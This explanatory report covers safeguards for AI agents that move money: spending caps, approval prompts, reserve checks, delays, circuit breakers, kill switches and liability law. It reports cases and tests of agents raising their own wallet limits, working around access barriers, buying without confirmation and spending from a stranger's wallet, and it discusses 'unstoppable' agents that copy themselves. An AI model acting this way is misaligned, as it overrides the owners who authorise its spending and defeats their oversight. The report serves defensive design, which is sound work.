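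PYUSD has six decimals, and the amount minted was exactly a million times too large. In *Three Trillion PyUSD Minted*, whose title misstates the amount by a factor of 100, Falk thinks an employee probably typed the amount in the token's smallest units and the software then converted it again. This is the best explanation because it accounts for the exact factor. Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, an article for the security company Halborn, instead blames a typo. DL News reports an earlier error of the same kind in 2019, when Tether created $5 billion of its stablecoin instead of $50 million and its chief technology officer blamed the decimals.

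Falk counts 111 blocks between the mint and the burn, or about 22 minutes at 12 seconds per block. PYUSD's price briefly moved away from a dollar, and the lending service Aave froze its PYUSD markets, but no customer lost money. Paxos could undo the error because the tokens had never left its own wallets. If it had minted them straight to a customer, it could not simply have burned them from its own balance.

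Even a crude limit, such as a quota of 1 billion PYUSD, would have let the wallet mint the intended 300 million but blocked the 300 trillion. Falk also suggests having the software warn anyone who tries to create more PYUSD than there are US dollars in circulation.

Behnke says a single key had unlimited minting rights. The code of a supply-control contract shown on the block explorer Fraxscan, apparently from Paxos's newer token software, makes limits for each minter optional. Whatever Paxos's settings were that day, they allowed it to mint 300 trillion tokens. Falk questions why an everyday company wallet could mint at all, when Paxos could have used a separate address for minting. An agent that handled routine transfers from such a wallet would also have been able to mint tokens.

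### Signatures, delays and reserves

A quota large enough for a stablecoin company's normal business still allows costly mistakes. Requiring several signatures for large mints would add a check, provided the signers don't all rely on the same faulty request. If the signers are three copies of one agent, for example, they could all approve the same wrong amount.

Resolv, which issued a dollar token called USR, should have required several signatures to mint tokens, but it required them to pause the system instead. In March 2026 an attacker stole the one key needed to complete mints and created 80 million USR. OAK Research's *The Resolv (USR) Hack* (2026) reports that pausing required four signatures, which partly explains why Resolv took about three hours to do it. By then the attacker had sold enough USR to take out roughly $25 million.

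A time delay gives people a chance to notice a bad request before it creates anything. M0's *PYUSDx Issuance (IssuerGateway)* describes one for a token called PYUSDx:

1. An operator proposes an amount and a recipient.
2. The proposal waits. Until the wait ends, the operator who made it can cancel it.
3. An account with a separate executor role completes the mint before the proposal expires.

At the last step, the contract checks again that the proposer is still an operator, so removing a faulty agent from that role also stops its pending mints. An agent could reasonably have the operator role, but if it also had the executor role, it could approve its own mistake after the wait unless somebody else intervened.

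Checking against reserves addresses the claims directly. If S is the number of units in existence, m the number requested and R the value of the reserves in dollars, the contract should allow a mint only when

S + m ≤ R

The 300 trillion PYUSD that Paxos created by mistake would have failed this test. Paxos says it creates and destroys PYUSD to match the cash moving in and out of its reserve, but the error shows that its contract did not enforce this.

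Resolv's contract didn't compare the amount minted with the customer's deposit either. OAK Research says the attacker deposited $300,000, but also that one of the three $100,000 deposits belonged to an ordinary user. The $200,000 reported in The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026) is therefore more likely, and at that figure each dollar deposited produced 400 USR.

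Reserve checks are harder when the dollars sit in a bank, because a contract can't read a bank balance. Someone has to report it, and an agent that both reports the balance and mints against it could make the same mistake in both steps. Some issuers build in a related rule. Runtime Verification's *Matrixdock RWA Audit Stellar* (2026) lists a "mint budget (reserve backing)" among the properties a token system should always satisfy.

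### Which controls would have stopped Grok's tokens?

The controls on existing tokens would not have stopped the 17 launches through Grok and Bankrbot in March 2025. Clanker created DRB's entire supply at launch, and memecoins have no reserves to check.

| Control | Would it have stopped the launches? |
|---|---|
| Login by the account's owner before a first launch | Yes, unless someone at xAI had signed in |
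| No wallet without the owner's consent | Yes, for launches from Grok's wallet |
| Refusing commands from other bots | Yes, if Bankrbot was acting on Grok's replies |
| Preview and delay | Yes, if xAI saw the preview and declined, or if no reply meant no launch |
| Bankr's current limit of 50 launches a day | No, it would have allowed all 17 |
| Fixed supply, minter quota or reserve check | No |

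Some direct evidence supports refusing other bots' commands, since the launches stopped on the day Bankr blocked Grok. But requiring consent for the wallet would have been better, because it doesn't depend on recognising bots, and without a wallet there would have been no trading fees for outsiders to steal. Users could still have launched DebtReliefBot from their own wallets, using a name Grok had suggested. Buyers would have been just as exposed to a fall in price, but the launch records would not have named Grok's wallet as the creator's.

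### When the agent doesn't use a launch tool

An agent can avoid a launch tool's controls by deploying a contract itself, which takes only the contract's code, a key and enough ether for the fee.

The owner can still limit which transactions the signer will sign. A rule that rejects transactions with no recipient would stop an agent from deploying a token contract directly, but not from using a service that deploys one for it. Bitbond's *Token Tool API*, made for creating many tokens quickly and automatically, has the user's wallet sign a call to Bitbond's own contract, so the transaction has a recipient. An allowlist of contracts and actions would block both routes, as long as Bitbond's contract isn't on it.

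Even this covers only the keys the owner knows about. An agent that can run code can generate a new key for free, and limiting its funds may not stop it from using that key, as the OpenAI research model showed.

Controls in an existing token's contract are harder to bypass, because deploying a new contract doesn't change them. An agent could create a token, call it USDC and give itself a trillion units, but the real USDC contract would still let only approved minters create tokens, within their allowances. The people at risk would be those who bought the copy by mistake.

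## When does human approval help?

The supplies agent in the spending-cap example needed its owner's approval for a $450 annual licence, which exceeded its $150 payment cap. Approval works well in cases like this, where a fixed rule gives the wrong answer and a person can quickly tell the right one. It works much less well when someone has to review requests all day.

### When to ask

Visa's experimental agent wallet asks for approval before every payment by default. This means every payment is reviewed, but the owner has to be available whenever the agent tries to buy something. With a threshold, only larger payments need approval. An agent could still pay a $900 bill without approval in ten parts of $90, so the threshold should also count what the agent has recently paid the same recipient.

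Another rule requires approval before the first payment to a new recipient. This would catch a false invoice with a stranger's account number, provided an existing supplier with a changed account number also counts as a new recipient. It would miss a false invoice from a supplier the owner has already approved.

The owner can also approve a whole plan in advance, such as a trip with a hotel under $400 and a train under $150. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 comparison of approval designs, lists the coding agent Devin among the products that work this way. However, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) warns that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. If the hotel is full, the agent should ask the owner to approve a new plan.

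People seem to push back on plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some plan rejections may just be requests for a different approach, so the gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully than permission requests.

### What the approver has to see

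If Lobstar Wilde's wallet had required Pash's approval for the transfer that emptied it, a prompt showing only a raw address and the figure 52,439,000 LOBSTAR would not have helped him much, since even an ordinary tip came to tens of thousands of tokens. A better prompt would have shown that the transfer was worth about $441,000, included all the LOBSTAR in the wallet, and could not be reversed. It would also have shown whether the agent had paid that address before.

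An approval prompt that shows the amount in dollars can reveal a decimal mistake, unless the wallet converts the token using the same wrong scale. Showing the payment as a share of the balance still reveals the mistake in that case, because it divides one number of tokens by another and the scale cancels out. The recipient's name should come from the owner's own records, since anyone can put any name on an invoice. The owner should check these details more carefully when the payment can't be undone, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts state whether an action is reversible.

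Sometimes the error is in an earlier step. A $400 payment to a known supplier looks fine until the approver learns that the agent paid the same bill an hour ago. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much context of this kind helps. They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

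| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

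Giving people more information made a large difference. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain, because the study was small and its estimate is compatible with no effect. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the bad requests.

Many real approval prompts don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, users had approved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on their files. Blind signing, where users approve a transaction without seeing what it will do, causes the same problem with payments.

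### What a threshold costs

Suppose an agent makes 200 payments a day: two averaging $3,000, eight averaging $500, 30 averaging $100 and 160 averaging $10. One payment in 1,000 is wrong, whatever its size, and the company loses the full amount. Each review takes 33 seconds, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the wrong payments they check, roughly as with the best prompt in the study.

| Payments reviewed | Reviews per day | Time per day | Average daily loss below the threshold | Average daily loss the reviewer misses |
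|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $14.60 | $0 |
| Above $1,000 | 2 (1%) | 1 minute | $8.60 | $1.50 |
| Above $200 | 10 (5%) | 5.5 minutes | $4.60 | $2.50 |
| Above $50 | 40 (20%) | 22 minutes | $1.60 | $3.25 |
| All | 200 (100%) | 110 minutes | $0 | $3.65 |

Reviewing the two largest payments takes about a minute and saves $4.50 a day. Reviewing the 160 smallest takes 88 minutes and saves $1.20. On average, a review is worth its cost when

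payment > cost of the reviewer's time / (error rate × share of errors caught)

If the reviewer's time costs $36 an hour, 33 seconds costs 33 cents, and the break-even payment is 0.33 / (0.001 × 0.75) = $440. If payments to new recipients go wrong ten times as often, the break-even for them is $44, so they should have a lower approval threshold.

These averages leave out the worst days. A $200 threshold helps with errors that push a small payment above $200, but an agent stuck in a loop could make 200 payments of $199 and lose $39,800 without triggering a review. The threshold therefore needs to be combined with a daily cap on unreviewed spending.

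### How people respond to repeated prompts

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer stays alert. Much of the evidence on this comes from Claude Code, which asks users for permission before running commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

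In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and each saw a permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command at some point. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

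Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than someone protecting their own money. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people with the barest prompt still refused 45% of bad requests, but the gap between the two results is probably also partly due to how common bad requests were. Half the requests in that study were bad, which gave the volunteers a reason to look for them. Wrong payments are likely to be rare, so Anthropic's experiment is the closer comparison in this respect. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of wrong payments, the $440 break-even point would rise to about $2,400.

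Many users avoid approval prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to the failure. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews under time pressure. If a wallet raises its approval threshold after a long run of approvals, it could therefore be responding to the user's habit rather than their trust.

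People had the same trouble with permission prompts long before AI agents, and security researchers call it approval fatigue. Hossain and colleagues review some of the older research. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found, more encouragingly, that how well warnings worked depended strongly on their design.

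A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations from an AI can make people rely on it too much. An agent that explains why a payment is fine may therefore make its owner less careful, unless the explanation also makes the payment easier to check.

Another option is to reduce the number of approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's finding that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, cut prompts by 84%. A spending cap can also reduce prompts for payments. An automated reviewer can replace many prompts too, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, warns that users may have little or no control over how the reviewer decides.

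### Do agents ask when they should?

An approver can stop a payment only if the agent asks first. When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it said the agent would aim to ask before completing a purchase. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model made 13 errors in a test of 100 everyday tasks without safeguards. Five were potentially severe or hard to reverse, including an order for the wrong food. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from these errors by about 90%.

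On a separate set of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. The following month, it bought Fowler's eggs without asking. OpenAI also considered some financial tasks too risky even with confirmation, so Operator was supposed to refuse banking transactions and stock trades.

OpenAI's *o3 CUA System Card*, which covers a later version of Operator, repeats the promise that the agent will ask users to confirm transactions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on its confirmation test for financial transactions, and the other six models in the GPT-5.6 system card scored at least as high. All seven scored lower on confirmations in general, between 0.91 and 0.94.

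OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a harder test, with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions designed to cause mistakes. OpenAI ran it with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling the model when to stop and ask. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. The results show that a model with a high score on the simpler test can still spend without permission, though they don't measure how often this happens in everyday use.

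The model has to interpret the policy's text, so it still decides whether a particular step needs approval. Software in front of the signer can instead hold every payment above $200, regardless of the model's assessment. But even when the agent requests approval, the owner may miss the error. If an agent requests approval 98% of the time and its owner catches 13.6% of the errors submitted, the approval process stops about 13% of all errors.

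### Keeping the agent out of the approval channel

Approval protects the owner only if the agent can't grant it. Jones (2026), in *AI Agents Raised Crypto Spending Limits in Controlled Tests*, reports that researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale found agents could raise their own wallet limits. The owner should therefore approve payments through a device or login the agent can't use. Changes to caps, thresholds and the list of permitted recipients need the same protection.

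The approval must also apply only to the payment the owner saw. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage computer systems, describes a gateway that holds each request and shows a person its exact details and the result of a trial run. The gateway ties the approval to a hash, a short code calculated from the request that changes if any detail does, and the approval eventually expires. If a payment system worked this way, approval for $300 to one supplier could not release $3,000 or pay somebody else. The approval prompt should take its facts from the held request, because the agent's summary could be wrong.

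An owner's refusal must also stop the purchase. In another of OpenAI's tests, models ran into barriers such as access-denied errors while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low and nobody's money was involved, but an agent whose owner rejects a purchase might similarly try another shop or card. The software should block further payments for that purchase until the owner allows them.

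### Which payments to send to a person

Approval is most useful for payments that are rare, large compared with the balance or hard to undo, especially when the owner has relevant information that the software lacks. It often helps with changes to a supplier's bank details and first payments to a new recipient, because the owner may know whether the company has dealt with the recipient before. Any increase in the agent's own limits needs approval, as do token launches, even though launches cost almost nothing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, despite its testers' poor results.

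Caps and allowlists suit small, routine payments to known recipients better than human approval does. At $36 an hour, a 33-second review costs 33 cents, slightly more than the average x402 payment of about 32 cents. Human review is also unsuitable for very frequent payments. If an agent made two payments a second and sent 5% of them to a person, reviewing one day's payments would take 79 hours.

Nobody has established how many payments a person can review carefully in a day. Anthropic's figures suggest staying well below 50 in one sitting, though they come from coding. If a threshold produces more requests than the owner can read, the owner can raise the threshold and lower the daily cap on unreviewed spending. A company could also test whether its reviewers would catch a bad payment by occasionally inserting a fake one that the signer would never execute.

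## Can a wrong transaction be stopped or reversed?

When a reviewer misses a bad payment, the owner's chance of getting the money back depends largely on how the agent paid. The owner may be able to dispute a card payment months later, but usually can't cancel a blockchain transfer after the first few seconds.

### How long a mistake stays correctable

Settlement finality is the point after which the system that carried a payment can't undo it. After that, the owner needs help from the recipient, or from someone with power over the recipient's account, to get the money back.

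| How the agent paid | Time to correct a mistake | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Usually up to 120 days under Visa's rules | The complaint fits a listed reason, such as fraud, non-delivery or a wrong amount |
| US bank transfer through ACH, a batch network | Five banking days for the sender to reverse it | The payment was a duplicate or had the wrong amount, date or recipient |
| US wire transfer | Until the bank carries out the order | After that, cancelling requires the banks' agreement |
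| Instant bank transfer | Seconds | After that, the recipient usually has to agree to a refund |
| USDC or USDT (stablecoins) | Until the recipient exchanges the tokens | The issuer agrees to freeze them |
| Ether, SOL and most memecoins | Seconds | After that, only the recipient can send them back |

A cardholder can seek a chargeback, in which their bank takes the money back from the seller's bank. US federal rules also give credit card holders 60 days after a statement is sent to report a billing error in writing. The seller can contest a chargeback, and the listed reasons for one cover sellers' mistakes better than agents'. The eggs that Operator ordered for Fowler arrived, so he couldn't have claimed non-delivery.

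The sender has five days to try to reverse an ACH payment, but the reversal can fail if the recipient has already emptied the account.

Instant transfers leave even less time. EU rules require instant euro payments to arrive within ten seconds, and the American RTP network doesn't let a sender revoke a payment, although the sender's bank can ask for the money back. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before sending. This check would catch a false invoice that pairs a real supplier's name with a thief's account, unless the agent ignores the warning, but it wouldn't catch a wrong amount.

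Blockchain transactions are "final by design", with no operator who can reverse a fraudulent one, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the multi-university Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts. The survey also notes that Circle and Tether, which issue USDC and USDT, can freeze tokens and do so to enforce sanctions. A freeze stops the recipient from moving the tokens but doesn't return them. An owner whose agent used the wrong address would also have to persuade the issuer to act in a case unrelated to sanctions.

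A wallet's owner can try to cancel an ether transfer until it is included in a block. To do this, the owner signs a replacement with the same transaction number and a higher fee. Validators can include only one of the two and will usually choose the one with the higher fee. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the owner has to notice the mistake almost immediately. A transfer takes about 13 minutes to become final, but the owner can't cancel it during that time if it is already in a block.

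Reversing a settled transfer would take the cooperation of the people who run the network, which the owner of a single trading agent can't expect after a mistaken trade. Such a reversal followed a theft in June 2016, when an attacker took about 3.6 million ether from The DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about four weeks, and in that time most of Ethereum's users agreed to change the ledger. Others refused and kept the old version, which still runs as Ethereum Classic.

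### One transfer and a late alert

The AI trading agent Lobstar Wilde sent away all its LOBSTAR in a single transaction. *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User* (Le, 2026) reports that the recipient began selling within roughly 15 minutes and raised about $50,000, though other reports put the figure at $40,000. If Pash had used monitoring software that alerted him two minutes after the transfer, all the tokens would already have been gone.

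| Time | What happens | What could still prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | The agent requests the transfer | A delay, a spending cap or a balance check |
| Within seconds | The network settles the transfer | The recipient returns the tokens, or someone freezes them |
| 2 minutes | Pash gets the alert | The same; a kill switch is too late |
| Within about 15 minutes | The recipient starts selling | Freezing whatever the recipient got in exchange |

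Pash would have had about 13 minutes before the sale to find someone with the power to freeze LOBSTAR, if anyone had it, and persuade them to use it. After the sale, a freeze would have hurt the people who had just bought the tokens without affecting the recipient's money. Even if an alert had reached him after ten seconds, the transfer would already have settled, and he would still have needed someone to freeze the tokens.

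An alert after two minutes is more useful when the agent repeats an error. The agent in the earlier example sent $50 to the wrong account twice a second. If the account started with $20,000, the agent would have sent $12,000 by the time of the alert, and stopping it immediately would save the remaining $8,000. If the owner took another ten minutes to respond, the account would already be empty.

A delay can help with a single large payment only if it lasts longer than it takes to notice the error and cancel the payment. If the alert takes two minutes and the owner usually responds within half an hour, a one-hour delay is enough during the day but not at night. OpenAI took 91 days to discover that its model had spent money from a stranger's wallet, which is longer than any practical delay.

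### Delays, simulations and circuit breakers

Some controls act on one transaction, while others stop the agent altogether.

| Control | What it watches | Who triggers it | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Large payments and new recipients | Software starts the wait, and the owner can cancel the payment | Smaller payments to known recipients |
| Simulation before signing | The predicted effect of one transaction | Software in front of the signer | All other transactions |
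| Circuit breaker | The number, total or pattern of payments | Software, or the owner by hand | Open orders, existing holdings and token allowances |
| Kill switch | Nothing, unless monitoring software is connected to it | The owner, a service provider or the monitoring software | Anything that doesn't depend on the component it stops |

A payment that needs human approval is blocked if nobody responds, while a delayed payment goes through unless somebody objects. Delays therefore suit payments that are usually right and not urgent, such as a large monthly invoice. They work badly for trades because the price may move during the delay.

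A simulation runs a transaction against a copy of the blockchain's current state and reports what would change, without sending it. For Lobstar Wilde's transfer, it would have shown the wallet's LOBSTAR balance falling to zero with nothing received in return. Software that checks transactions before they reach the signer could reject any with that result. The agent could misread or ignore the result if it ran the simulation itself.

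A simulation's result can also go out of date before the real transaction runs. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) lists outdated readings and wrong assumptions about transaction order among the causes of contract failures, and both can make a simulation wrong. An agent might simulate a purchase of 1,000 tokens but receive only 600 because other purchases went through first. Setting a minimum in the transaction prevents this, because the contract then cancels the exchange if it can't deliver that amount. A purchase the owner didn't want can still pass both the simulation and the minimum.

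*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a circuit breaker as an automated halt that limits the consequences of a failure once a threshold is crossed. It can apply to one agent or a whole market. A circuit breaker can suspend an agent until somebody investigates the problem, whereas a spending cap blocks a payment that is too large but lets the agent try a smaller one.

A circuit breaker's threshold determines which failures it catches. A limit of ten payments a minute would stop the agent that paid the wrong account twice a second, but not Albergotti's slower $5 charges. A weekly limit of $100 would have caught those. Neither rule would stop one huge transfer unless the circuit breaker also checked the amount before the transfer was signed.

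In November 2026, Coinbase added a loss-based circuit breaker to its trading tool for agents. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026), users set a percentage loss for their portfolio, and the agent stops placing trades if the portfolio loses more than that. Trading resumes only when the user turns it back on in the app. The agent's existing holdings can keep losing value in the meantime.

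An ordinary fall in the market could also trigger a loss threshold even though the agent had made no mistake. The threshold could also miss a mistaken purchase that pushed up the price of a thinly traded token, because the purchase would look like a gain. Coinbase's new controls also include limits per trade and per 24 hours, which don't depend on the portfolio's value in this way.

### What keeps running after a kill switch

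A kill switch is supposed to halt all of an agent's transactions at once, but some products with that name stop less than that. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a switch from the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its access to the company network. That would stop new requests from the agent, but it may not cancel a payment instruction the agent has already sent to another system, as Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out.

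Other payments and processes can continue without the agent. An exchange can still fill the agent's open orders, and a bank can still make its scheduled payments. A contract with permission to take 50,000 USDC can still take it. A seller can still collect on a payment authorisation the agent signed, until it expires. Rented servers keep adding to the bill, which would matter to the owner of an agent like the one that joined DN42. Contracts the agent deployed keep running, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) notes that not even their authors can recall them.

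A payment kill switch therefore has to revoke the agent's ability to sign and then deal with what the agent has already set in motion. With a smart-contract account, the owner can do this in four steps:

1. Revoke the agent's session key.
2. Cancel its open orders and scheduled payments.
3. Set its token allowances to zero.
4. Shut down its servers and pause its contracts, if they have a pause function.

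The third step, cancelling the allowances, takes a signed transaction and a network fee. If the switch disabled the account's only key, nobody could sign that transaction, so the owner needs a separate main key and some ether for fees. An ordinary Ethereum account is harder to protect because nobody can revoke its private key. If an agent or a thief has copied the key, the owner has to move everything to a new account before the agent or thief moves it elsewhere.

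Someone also has to know when to use the switch. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part was knowing in time which agent to stop. Automated monitoring can help, but Allen and colleagues report that AI tools for detecting crypto fraud work best in controlled settings with plenty of training data. Public examples of agents' payment mistakes are scarce, so those mistakes may be harder to detect.

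OpenAI wants to automate both detection and response. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it overhauled its response system, aiming to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

If people operate the kill switch, the owner has to decide in advance who may use it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the software vendor or the customer's head of technology should have this authority. A switch that everyone may use can still go unused. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who was caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died.

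Requiring too many people to approve a pause is also dangerous, as suggested by Resolv's pause, which needed four signatures and was slow. A company could let any one of several named employees stop an agent but require two to restart it.

Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop was possible but missing, agentic systems mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while in cases of informational and economic harm, more often nobody had the legal authority to stop the system. The 80% is only a rough indication of how often a payment agent would keep running, because two language models classified the incidents and the incidents cover far more than payments.

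### Agents that nobody can switch off

Allen and colleagues argue that bad reviews and reputation scores can't keep agents safe, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. They recommend building safeguards into the infrastructure instead. Caps and rate limits would restrict agents in advance, and circuit breakers would automatically suspend an agent's permissions if it spent unusually fast or departed from its declared behaviour.

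That assumes somebody controls the permissions. The survey uses the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might deploy one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. The survey lists as an open research question how to detect and shut down such an agent on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. It therefore makes a stronger case that emergency shutdown mechanisms are needed than that they would work.

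The evidence that agents can escape in this way is limited too. The survey cites tests in which models copied themselves on the same machine. Other models completed many, but not all, of the steps needed to spread to outside computers, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. The survey also argues that having a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, since its operator can still turn off the servers.

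Special hardware can weaken the operator's control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes secure chips in which an agent generates and seals its own keys, so that even the person who deployed it can't extract them or sign in its place. Its example is Spore.fun, a system launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and launch tokens to pay for their operation. An operator who lost control of such an agent couldn't revoke its keys or move its money to safety.

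But an agent can still be stopped even when its operator can no longer change its rules. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on Solana whose developer, on 2 August 2026, permanently gave up the power to change its blockchain programs. The agent still halts if its wallet runs out of money. It also needs a signature made with the operator's key and, for each step, a mathematical proof produced by the operator's computer. The operator can stop the agent at any time by withholding either one.

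Cutting off money and computing power may therefore work when revoking keys does not. Axios reports that companies are trying a similar combination of detecting suspicious behaviour, stopping agents and shutting down the resources they need. The IC3 survey places more emphasis on guardrails built with blockchain tools. It may be somewhat optimistic about those tools, because industry partners help fund IC3 and one of the survey's editors is chief scientist at the blockchain company Chainlink Labs.

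### What a stop can cost

Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause a loss. Suppose an agent buys $10,000 of ether on one exchange to sell at a slightly higher price on another, and a circuit breaker trips between the two trades. If ether falls by 3% before the owner can sell, the owner loses $300. Stopping an agent that manages a loan could lead to a larger loss, because the lender may sell the collateral if nobody adds to it in time. If both trades take place on one blockchain, the agent can often put them in a single transaction that either completes both or cancels both.

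False alarms are likely to outnumber real ones when faults are rare. Suppose an agent develops a serious fault in one hour out of 1,000, and its circuit breaker detects 90% of these faults but also trips in 1% of normal hours. Over 100,000 hours, the breaker would stop the agent 90 times for real faults and 999 times by mistake, so only about one stop in 12 would be justified. Each false alarm delays payments to suppliers. After many of them, the person responsible may start resetting the breaker without checking for a fault, much as people approve permission prompts out of habit.

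A stop can also affect far more people than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. Bankr halted transactions across its platform when an attacker got into 14 wallets. Giving each agent its own key and account lets the owner stop one without stopping the rest.

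A pause that the owner can lift is a safer way to stop a smart contract than a command that destroys it, especially if an automated monitor can trigger the stop. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* classifies destroying or disabling a contract as irreversible and warns that assets locked inside a faulty one may be impossible to recover.

Controls that freeze funds can be abused. A thief who stole the key to a pause function might be unable to spend anything but could block every payment and demand a ransom. A competitor who knew what triggered a shop's circuit breaker could send the shop's agent a burst of refund requests and halt the shop's business for the afternoon.

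Stablecoin issuers can freeze the tokens of anyone who holds them. They can use this power to freeze stolen tokens, but also to block an innocent customer, and the IC3 survey lists resistance to censorship as one reason to prefer blockchain payments. For an agent's own account, the owner can limit misuse by making a freeze expire after 24 hours unless a second person renews it. But if the freeze expires before anyone fixes the fault, the agent will start making the same mistake again.

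## Who bears the loss, and what do regulators require?

Suppose an amateur photographer tells an agent to buy a camera lens, and it orders a different one for $2,000 that doesn't fit her camera. Nobody tricked the agent, and the shop delivered what the agent ordered. If the shop doesn't give a refund, the loss falls on the photographer, her bank, the shop or the company that runs the agent, depending largely on where she lives and how the agent paid. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that US law doesn't hold software legally responsible, so the agent itself can't owe anything.

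### Is she bound by the order?

In most of the US, a person is probably bound by the contracts her AI agent makes. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the act, reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. The act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool and make its user responsible for what it does. The drafters expected that software might one day learn and write its own instructions, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

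Section 10 deals with mistakes. West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, lets a person cancel an order she got wrong while dealing with someone else's software if the software gave her no chance to correct it. She must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This could help a photographer who mistyped the model number on the shop's website, but not one whose own agent chose the wrong lens. The second photographer has to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually releases a buyer only if the seller had reason to know about the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

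Another part of section 10 lets the buyer cancel if both sides agreed to a security procedure that would have caught an error and only the shop skipped it. This rule might apply to a shop that agreed to check the signed mandates in Google's AP2 protocol but didn't. However, the section covers errors in transmission, and a court might not count an agent's bad choice as one.

### Did she authorise the payment?

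Whether her bank has to refund the payment is a separate question, which Regulation E governs for US debit cards and consumers' electronic bank transfers. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave her card or login to, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

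The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, is even stricter. If a consumer lets a relative or co-worker make transfers and that person exceeds the authority she gave, she is fully liable.

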